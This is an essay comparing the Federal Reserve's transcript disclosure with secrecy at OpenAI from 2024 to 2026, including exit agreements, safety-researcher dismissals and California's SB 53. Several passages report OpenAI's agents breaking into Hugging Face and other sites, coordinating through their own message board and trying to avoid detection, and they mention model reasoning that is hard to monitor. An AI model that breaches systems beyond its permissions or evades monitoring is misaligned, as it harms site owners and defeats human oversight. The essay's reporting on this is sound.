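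In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, chair of the House Banking Committee, was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* adds that news of decisions by the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) seemed to be leaking to the press. Most FOMC members learned about the transcripts that October, particularly during a conference call on the 15th. Gonzalez had asked what records existed, but none of the 16 Fed officials who testified to his committee four days after the call mentioned the transcripts (Texas Observer (1994)). He did obtain detailed notes of the call, according to American Banker's *Gonzalez says he has notes on FOMC discussions of measures to block*.

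Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, had warned Congress that the Fed's policymakers could not debate freely if half-formed ideas might become public, and that the record would become a "sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to publish its old transcripts with a five-year delay. In February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings, though policymakers had expected this since late 1993.

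This let economists compare what members had said when they thought nobody outside would ever know with what the same people said once they knew that everything would be published. Researchers can rarely observe such private conversations, because the participants usually either leave no record or know that there is one.

### Did members disagree less?

Meade (2005) read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Members formally voted against the decision only 7.5 per cent of the time, but in discussion they disagreed roughly 30 per cent of the time. Meade notes a similar gap in a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found dissent in 40 per cent of the justices' private votes and 9 per cent of their official ones.

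*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses these records to compare the years before and after 1993. After allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, it finds that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. Formal votes had always been public, so publishing the transcripts should not have affected them, and in the statistical model it did not. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it, presumably because readers would now see them change sides.

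Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted dissents by voting members in the same data. They left out 1993 and compared 32 meetings before that year with 32 after it. Their rate of spoken dissent is well below Meade's 30 per cent, so the change between the two periods matters more than the level in either.

| Dissents by voting members | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
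| Spoken, by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Spoken, by bank presidents | 31 | 22 |
| Formal votes, by governors | 16 | 2 |
| Formal votes, by bank presidents | 19 | 11 |

Formal dissents fell by 63 per cent, more than the 44 per cent fall in spoken ones, even though the rules on publishing votes had not changed, so something else was probably making the committee more united. Woolley and Gardner, in LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017), suggest that new members were more moderate and that Greenspan may have worked harder for agreement. They also argue that there had never been much open disagreement with him and that the reduction was small. An easier economy is a less likely explanation, because Swank and colleagues found that the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the later period.

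Swank and colleagues think members moved the real debate elsewhere. Greenspan had predicted this too, telling Congress that members would settle matters one to one before the meeting. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, confirmed in his memoirs that Greenspan visited governors individually beforehand. Later, the governors discussed policy at their own meeting the day before the official one, and Meyer found that exchange much more genuine. The bank presidents did not attend these talks, which would explain why dissent fell less among them.

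The change among governors lasted. From 1957 to 2013, governors cast 208 dissenting votes and presidents cast 241, but Calomiris (2020) reports that only four of the 76 dissents after 1993 came from governors. He thinks members settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. But the drop in governors' dissents doesn't prove that the transcripts led members to debate in private. Meyer joined the Fed in 1996, so he could not say from experience whether private talks had been less common before 1993.

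### Better prepared and more cautious

Meade and Stasavage looked only for a harmful effect. Hansen and colleagues also tested whether members worked harder when they knew that people would read what they said. They call this effect "discipline" and the reluctance to stand out "conformity".

Hansen and colleagues studied the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members presented their views of the economy, which they had weeks to prepare. In the second, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the others responded, so they had to improvise more. A computer program grouped words that tend to occur together into 40 topics and estimated how much of each member's speech fell under each topic. Hansen and colleagues used the disagreements Meade had recorded to work out which topics went with dissent, and used those topics to estimate how likely each later speech was to express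 dissent.

A simple comparison of the years before and after 1993 would also pick up changes in the economy and in the way economists talk. Another flaw is that the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly in 1994, according to its *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*. Editors may have removed short interruptions. Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more to gain or lose from each published remark. The main analysis covers 1989 to 1997 and includes only the 19 people who were on the committee when the news came out.

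The last column of the table shows how much more newcomers changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before publication.

| What changed after 1993 | Whole committee | Newcomers relative to veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, policy discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements made, policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
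| Questions asked, policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | No significant change | +3.5% |

Newcomers also covered subjects in the economic discussion that their colleagues did not, but they kept to fewer topics in the policy discussion. So the same people prepared more thoroughly and then took less part in the argument. Researchers have rarely measured both responses to exposure in the same individuals, as they did here, and the result suggests that deterrence and caution can occur together.

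The evidence for discipline is stronger than the evidence for conformity. Newcomers became only about three percentage points more likely to go along with Greenspan, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used 70 topics instead of 40. They also found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent. The fall in questions is much larger, but members reading from prepared statements will ask fewer questions even if they are not afraid to disagree.

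Several checks support the main comparison. When Hansen and colleagues pretended the change had happened in October 1990, the pattern disappeared. When they left out the governors, who could talk to Greenspan in private, the results became stronger. The results also tended to become stronger when they left out four members who had found out about the transcripts earlier in 1993.

To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how closely the member's topics matched those that other members raised later, giving more weight to influential members. Newcomers gained influence after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to veterans, depending on the measure. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

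That is a reasonable reading, but the measure shows only which subjects the committee took up, not whether it set better interest rates. Members who expect historians to read their words may also quote more figures to look well informed. And the program could not count questions that members never asked, for example if a newcomer noticed a mistake in Greenspan's reasoning and said nothing.

The exposure was also mild, because it came five years later and members risked embarrassment rather than prosecution. Above all, they could not turn the recorder off. Staff at GM and Google could decide what to write or keep, and many chose to leave fewer records. The Fed's members could avoid the record only by talking elsewhere, which was easier for governors who worked in the same building than for presidents scattered across the country. The gain in preparation may therefore depend on the record being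 compulsory, which is relevant to the record-keeping duties that some AI laws impose.

Freedom of information laws let the public request government documents but usually leave officials some choice about what to write down. Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) interviewed British officials and found little firm evidence that Britain's law had led them to write less. But the historians Eriksson and Östberg argue that officials in Sweden, where public access dates from 1766, keep sensitive matters out of the files.

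## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's managers have had much more freedom to decide what their staff can say, know and show to outsiders than the Federal Reserve's policymakers, who could not stop their meetings from being recorded. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI's managers had to respond to repeated exposures. California's AI statute, SB 53, took effect only in January 2026, so their earlier responses were to bad publicity, not to a new protection law.

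### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. The news site Vox, which obtained the agreements, reported that anyone who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. In two cases, the employee had seven days to sign. Daniel Kokotajlo became the best-known employee to refuse.

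OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do this. Chief executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so he may not have known about the clause. But the threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees couldn't know that it wouldn't.

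OpenAI backed down within about a week of the first report. The following month, CNBC reported that the company had also changed its rules on selling shares.

| Term | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity | OpenAI could cancel it if a departing employee refused to sign | OpenAI gave up this power |
| Promise not to criticise OpenAI | Lifelong, in the standard exit papers | Dropped, and former staff released unless the promise was mutual |
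| Share sales organised by OpenAI | OpenAI could exclude former staff | Former staff can sell on the same terms as current staff |
| Confidentiality | Former staff had to keep company information secret | Unchanged |

The need to protect secrets can't explain the promise not to criticise OpenAI, because the confidentiality terms already covered secrets. A former employee can call the company reckless without revealing any secrets to a rival. The promise protected OpenAI's reputation, and it wasn't a response to exposure, because OpenAI was using it before anyone made it public.

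OpenAI's retreat shows that publicity can lead a company to drop such a contract when no law has made it do so. Publicity may have worked so quickly because OpenAI depends on people who can easily find another job. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that pay packages for the most sought-after AI researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives them great influence over their employers. Departing retail staff would have found it much harder to get their severance agreements changed.

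### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

Some staff thought the retreat had not gone far enough. On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, they also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

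Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) summarises the letter, and VentureBeat printed it in full. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. If these routes failed, they wanted companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public.

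OpenAI had by then conceded the point about criticism. In response to the other points, it said it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, and it later published its policy on raising concerns. None of this gave staff permission to take concerns to an independent organisation on their own initiative, and the lack of that permission became the central issue two years later.

In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to waive any reward for reporting to the regulator and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Either term would probably break the SEC's rule against impeding reports, which also applies to unlisted companies. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The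 complaint has apparently not led to a penalty.

Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan cited the insiders' warning in a letter to Altman. In another letter, released by Sen. Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict anti-retaliation rules and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI had them too.

OpenAI also faced complaints that it had become less willing to publish. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. His account resembles what Meta's researchers described, but he said his concerns about OpenAI's culture began before November 2023. He left before the exit agreements became public,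 so he can't have seen how managers reacted.

### Who could know about new models

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had also sharply reduced the number of staff with access to information about new algorithms and products. The company kept some of its technology on computers isolated from other networks, used fingerprint scans to control entry to certain rooms and blocked unapproved internet connections.

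OpenAI began tightening security in 2024, with the stated aim of stopping rivals and foreign spies from copying its work. It moved faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one.

The restrictions became known a year after OpenAI gave up its exit agreements in May 2024, which would also fit defensive secrecy. But work on the o1 model, which only cleared staff could discuss, must have been well under way by that May, since OpenAI released the model in September. A hacker had also broken into an internal forum in early 2023 and stolen details of OpenAI's technology, The New York Times reported in 2024.

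DeepSeek only partly justifies OpenAI telling fewer employees about its next algorithm. This secrecy does nothing to prevent distillation, because anyone with an account can collect a public model's answers and train another model on them. But DeepSeek showed that OpenAI had a capable rival eager to catch up, which made OpenAI's unpublished methods more valuable.

OpenAI restricted access to algorithms and designs, which are what a rival would steal. It has never said who was cleared, so it is harder to tell whether safety staff kept their access. Two outside organisations, Apollo Research and METR, tested o1 before its release, but they could study its behaviour without learning how it worked. Korbak and colleagues provide a better clue that some safety staff did keep access. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher, investigated why the reasoning of the later Astra models had become harder to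 monitor, so at least one person whose job was to raise objections knew about a sensitive design.

Other companies became more secretive without any scandal over exit agreements. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months to protect its competitive position. Competition would probably have led OpenAI to restrict information even if nobody had exposed its contracts.

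OpenAI staff had also asked for tighter controls. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), some of them had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information. Some came to think that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Restricting access can therefore be what internal whistleblowers wanted, even though it leaves fewer people who could become whistleblowers later.

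These restrictions are best explained by security, though only OpenAI knows how many safety researchers they shut out.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives put speed first, but the milder form of deterrence depends on managers acting on such internal warnings.

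OpenAI later provided evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On 29 October it said that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is easier than a live incident because the engineers who build the monitors already know what to look for. Even so, the result suggests that the two employees had identified a serious gap.

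OpenAI did not volunteer the warnings to Congress. On 10 August Representative Greg Casar of Texas led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent security lapses. OpenAI replied on 31 August. According to a follow-up letter from Casar's office, the company cited a conference presentation, a blog post, technical reports and assessments by METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety. It did not mention that staff had warned executives. The omission proves little unless Casar had asked about internal warnings, but it left the legislators with the impression that nobody had foreseen the accident, and they learned of the warnings from a newspaper.

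### Slow disclosure of other incidents

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. Later incidents involved a German wiki, an Australian Medicare site and the websites of American government agencies. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) lists them as reasons not to take the company's word. The three writers support whistleblowers and argue one side, but the basic facts come from news reports.

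OpenAI kept quiet about the German incident until outside investigators found it. Koch says the delay lasted weeks, while Nolan reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) that the company knew for months. Around the end of September, OpenAI said it had alerted more than 100 organisations to misbehaviour by its agents. Altman admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked", and OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure.

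A company can have a security reason not to publish how its agents broke into a website, because criminals could use the same method until the owner fixes the vulnerability. That justifies delaying the public announcement until the fix, but it does not justify a delay in telling the owner. The information would have embarrassed OpenAI and been of modest use to a rival, so protecting its reputation is a more likely motive for a delay of months. The delay could also have come from confusion, since a company that monitors its agents poorly may need a long time to work out what they have done.

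OpenAI also controlled what outside investigators could see. After the breach, it let METR and Redwood in for six days. That was more than it had to do, and METR used the time to produce a detailed report that embarrassed the company, but critics thought the time and access were inadequate. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026) referred to reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit.

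A company trying to hide the incident would probably not have invited METR. But six days was a short time to investigate agents that had set up their own message board to coordinate and had tried to avoid detection. Investigators with so little time depend heavily on employees who can tell them where to look.

### Three dismissals and the reasons given

Korbak was the main technical contact for METR during its investigation. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed him and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and was trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

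OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three researchers. It first told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It also referred to a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers published an open letter on 8 October, OpenAI replied that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

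The researchers have been more specific. The table combines their letter with posts they published separately. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Koch and Forlini, 2026) quotes the posts.

| Researcher | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
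| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Executives and board members knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening the message within minutes |

OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says he was told the reason in person, not in writing, so there is no document to check against the company's public statement. Employment lawyers often advise managers to write as little as possible about a dismissal, but the effect is the same as when General Motors held meetings without notes.

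The researchers do not deny that they talked to outsiders or that Balesni gave those outsiders material, but they deny that they went beyond their jobs or shared anything confidential. The dispute therefore depends largely on who decides whether a document still contains secrets after a researcher has edited it. Balesni says he checked with his managers. If OpenAI's rules left that judgement to him, he did nothing wrong, but if they required formal approval, he could have acted in good faith and still broken them. Wang's case differs because it concerns an e-mail she opened, not anything she told an evaluator.

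### Phone checks and disappearing messages

More details emerged later in October. Constantin reports that OpenAI dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. They had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. The company suspected them of passing on model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the researchers as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders look at them.

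An employer that suspects a leak has reason to be alarmed by self-deleting messages, but careful people also use them to protect sensitive conversations from hackers. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can prove whether they contained secrets.

Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were legally required to keep their messages, as Google was when it deleted its chats. OpenAI may have a rule against discussing its work in private chats, which would be reasonable for a company with valuable secrets. If it does, it could strengthen its case by publishing the rule.

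### What the law protects

Even if the researchers' account is correct, they may have no claim as whistleblowers. Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, wrote that California's protection does not cover employees who go to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law that protects disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said that the lack of legal protection did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgement until more facts were known.

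A good argument for his view is that dozens of organisations could call themselves safety groups, and a company can't check how well each of them guards its secrets, so those secrets are safer with a regulator. But few regulators have staff who could understand a subtle change in how a model reasons, whereas METR and Redwood employ people who study such things. This is why the Right to Warn signatories had asked for an independent organisation with the right expertise.

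It is also unclear whether the three were whistleblowers. Their letter describes no attempt to report wrongdoing at OpenAI. They say they were doing authorised work with outside experts and discussing safety in the way the company encouraged. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats employees who make legally protected reports, and stronger evidence of how it controls evaluators' sources.

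### The recorder behind the television

OpenAI had more reason than most companies to fear spies that autumn. On about 30 September, its staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint against an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room and had used an office tool to look up meeting rooms and calendars. On 5 October, they say, he came back and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff found a similar recorder in a bag containing his wallet.

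*Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that officials believe the employee wanted to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology. The charge is unproven, but if it is true, the threat came from an employee rather than a foreign hacker, so limiting what employees can find out is a sensible response.

The discovery of the recorder probably did not set off the investigation that led to the dismissals. OpenAI found the recorder only a day or so before news of the dismissals, and an investigation that included checks of personal phones can hardly have started and finished in that time. The discovery could still have made managers less forgiving when they decided what to do. Free Press Journal describes the dismissals as following the engineer's arrest, but the arrest came on 9 October, eight days after the news of the dismissals.

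Several other events in the preceding weeks could also explain the timing:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | METR publishes its report on the Hugging Face breach |
| 1 September | A press report reveals that part of Astra's reasoning will not be in readable language |
| 12 September | Altman calls "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea |
| 29 September | OpenAI's president signs a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside evaluator |
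| 30 September | OpenAI finds the recorder |
| 1 October | News of the dismissals breaks |

The timing does little to show whether OpenAI was punishing the researchers or looking for the source of a leak, because METR's report could support the first explanation and the press report about Astra the second. The three researchers deny being the source of the Astra story and say it damaged their own work, because they were trying to negotiate limits on such designs between companies. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of leaking it.

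*Bloomberg* reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Rivals would want that, just as they would want a model design, so it supports OpenAI's explanation. The choice of recipients supports the researchers' explanation, because METR and Redwood are not competitors and OpenAI had already allowed both to examine the incident. But even a trustworthy recipient can be hacked, and the chats with Greenblatt took place on phones that OpenAI did not control.

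Safety staff had access to sensitive designs before October, which suggests that OpenAI had not been trying to keep them uninformed. OpenAI then dismissed three of them. Whether it gives their replacements the same access and the same freedom to talk to METR will be better evidence of its motives than its statements so far.

OpenAI also tolerated a great deal of open dissent. According to the researchers' letter, 394 of its employees had signed the petition Pacing the Frontier, on the pace of AI development. Researchers criticised a political group to which the company's president had planned to give another $25 million, and he dropped the plan. If managers had wanted to punish people simply for speaking out, they could have acted against hundreds of employees. They acted against three who, by their own account, had dealt with outsiders or with an executive's e-mail. This makes a dispute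 over information a more plausible explanation than revenge for criticism.

But a company can enforce an information rule selectively. The most useful comparison would be with employees who shared similar details for other reasons, such as impressing a recruit or closing a deal. The researchers' case would look much weaker if OpenAI dismissed those employees too. If it only warned them, the rule was probably a pretext, or at least not the only reason for dismissing the researchers.

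### Earlier dismissals

Before these three dismissals, OpenAI had already dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. That was in April 2024, a month before the exit agreements became public. Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, could not establish what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had shown three outside researchers a document about future safety measures, after removing anything sensitive. He had also warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. The company said that his warnings had not led to his dismissal.

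His account closely resembles Balesni's. If both are accurate, OpenAI has treated unapproved sharing with outside safety researchers as grounds for dismissal since at least early 2024. The 2026 dismissals would then reflect an old policy rather than a reaction to the Hugging Face affair. Korbak and colleagues instead describe a sudden change in which normal conduct became a reason for dismissal within a month. The Hugging Face investigation may explain the difference, because it required much closer contact with outsiders than OpenAI had allowed before.

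According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that her coworkers will draw their own conclusions from that uncertainty.

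### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about OpenAI's dismissal of three people they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and the legislators wanted the pause to continue until there was independent oversight.

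The letter contained 11 sets of questions and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, although it may have sent one privately. The legislators were right to ask about earlier dismissals, because the answer would show whether OpenAI applies its rules consistently. But as members of the minority party, they can't compel the company to answer. California's attorney general, who issued a subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, has more power to obtain the evidence, though his inquiry is about cybersecurity incidents.

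### Anthropic

The exposure of OpenAI's exit agreements led people to look at other companies' contracts. In July 2024 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some former employees had signed promises not to disparage the company. He said they were free to disclose these promises and that Anthropic would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Anthropic had not threatened to take vested equity, but like OpenAI it changed its position only after outsiders raised the matter.

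In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticized the company's safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. Employees who expected to be punished would probably have kept quiet, so their support is evidence of a fairly open culture. It is not evidence that Anthropic would tolerate what OpenAI alleges, because the colleagues could endorse a public criticism without sharing a confidential document.

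OpenAI and Anthropic responded to Congress in much the same way. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Casar's office says he found neither company's reply about security incidents transparent enough. Anthropic said in September that it would let evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices, much as Altman had promised. Neither promise makes clear how much employees may tell the evaluators.

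### What staff may now write or tell evaluators

Korbak, Balesni and Wang say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The three know these colleagues well, but they no longer work at OpenAI themselves and have an interest in showing that it acted badly. Little Harbor interviewed Millstone's staff about such fears, but nobody independent has done this at OpenAI. People familiar with OpenAI's security still talked to Reuters for its November report, so the dismissals have not silenced everyone, although some of these sources may have left the company long ago.

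Korbak and Balesni say they lost their jobs over contacts with safety organisations, so the most obvious prediction is that staff will talk to METR only with a manager's approval and answer only the question asked. METR would still get the documents it requested, but an engineer who thought it had requested the wrong ones would be less likely to tell it so unprompted.

The phone checks could lead to fewer written records or more. Some employees will conclude that they should put nothing about safety in writing. Others will want proof that they had permission, so they will ask for it by e-mail and keep the reply. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Clear rules would make employees more likely to seek written permission, because they would have less to fear from a record of doing something they know is allowed.

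The law may also influence where employees take their concerns. If Bullock is right, California law gives some protection to employees who report to a manager or a government office, but not to those who message Redwood. A cautious researcher who has read about the dismissals should therefore prefer the protected channels. That would be an improvement if managers acted on internal warnings, but the two employees who warned about test monitoring used an internal channel, and the tests continued.

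## What the AI statutes do about secrecy

A law that only forbids retaliation leaves managers free to tell fewer people about a danger or to write less down. Most of the new laws for frontier AI developers also require companies to publish or report certain facts, so companies gain less by hiding those facts from their staff.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that have used or plan to use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which are those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In late January only OpenAI was publicly known to meet both tests, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. METR's comparison of the new laws (2026) lists Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers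 they govern.

### Who can report what in California

California already protected any employee who reported a breach of law to the government or within the company. SB 53 creates new duties for developers, so that protection now covers reports of more kinds of breach, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. If a danger involves no breach of law, SB 53 protects only a "covered employee" who reports it, meaning someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

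The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to injury, death or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

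A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

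Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them or another covered employee with authority to investigate. The press and outside safety organisations are not on the list, so these rules would not have covered what OpenAI's dismissed researchers told METR.

Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. General Motors' lawyers knew about the ignition switch lawsuits long before the company's general counsel did. A quarterly requirement like this makes it harder for people in the middle of a company to keep bad news from its leaders.

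### Objections and the case for a narrow law

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) calls these definitions unprecedented and expects companies to argue over every qualification in court. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Neither would hundreds of deaths in separate incidents, or a cyberattack of any size directed by a human. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

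Covered employees don't have to wait for an incident before raising a concern, because the statute protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. Luskin therefore overstates her objection that harm should not have to occur first. Her list of critical safety incidents also leaves out deception by a model, which requires no injury.

The high threshold also rewards companies for compartmentalising information. To have reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people could die, an employee needs to know what the model can do, which safeguards it has and who will be able to use it. Someone who has seen a single alarming test result may not know enough to qualify for protection.

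One argument for the narrow definition is that staff who work on these risks are the best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. Trade secrets are another concern. LawAI warned that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one employee who knew them. That is a good reason to limit who can receive a report, but a weaker one for limiting which employees can go to the Attorney General, who has to consider trade secrets before passing a report on.

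Politics probably mattered too. LawAI thought the bill's drafters had aimed to minimise controversy. An analysis for the California Assembly listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while two technology industry groups opposed it and the state's Chamber of Commerce wanted amendments. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments reduced the number of people eligible for protection. For example, an earlier draft covered contractors, but the final law does not. However, the casualty threshold was lowered from more than 100 people to more than 50, which broadened the law.

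### Giving fewer people risk duties

Only staff with risk duties can safely report a danger that breaks no law, so a company could reduce the number of protected witnesses by giving those duties to fewer people. It could do this without withholding information from anyone.

Suppose 100 employees know that a model is dangerous but lawful. Each reports it with a probability of 1 per cent if the law protects them and 0.2 per cent if it doesn't. If the law covers 40 of them, the chance that at least one person reports is 41 per cent. If it covers ten, the chance is 24 per cent. Reports sent through the anonymous channel are also easier to trace when fewer employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them to try.

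These numbers make the argument look stronger than it is, because the statute defines covered employees by their responsibilities, not their job titles. On a broad reading, it could cover everyone who works on information security, since the theft of model weights can be a critical safety incident. A company would then gain nothing by changing its job descriptions while the same people kept doing the work. On a narrow reading, the statute might cover only the few people who work on catastrophic risks, and the courts may have to decide which reading is right.

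Large developers also need safety staff to carry out the frameworks they must publish for managing catastrophic risk, and they can be penalized up to $1 million for each failure to follow them. Cutting the safety team to reduce the number of witnesses would make such failures more likely. The company would gain only where the danger was lawful, and exposure would do it the least harm in those cases.

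A company can discourage employees from speaking up simply by leaving them unsure whether the law protects them. Developers have to tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice in the workplace or by writing to them once a year. A company that chooses the yearly notice and reads the definition of "covered employee" narrowly will send it to few people. An engineer who receives nothing may conclude that the law offers no protection, even if a court might disagree.

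A company could also move the work to people the law doesn't protect. SB 53 covers employees in California but not contractors or staff elsewhere. Foreign companies appear to have done something similar with their accountants after the SEC's whistleblower programme began. The company would have to be careful where it moved the work, though, because New York protects contractors as well as employees, and both New York and Illinois protect people who report a serious danger even if no law has been broken.

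### What developers have to disclose

SB 53's main duties each make one kind of secrecy harder and leave another available.

| What SB 53 requires | Secrecy it makes harder | Secrecy it leaves open |
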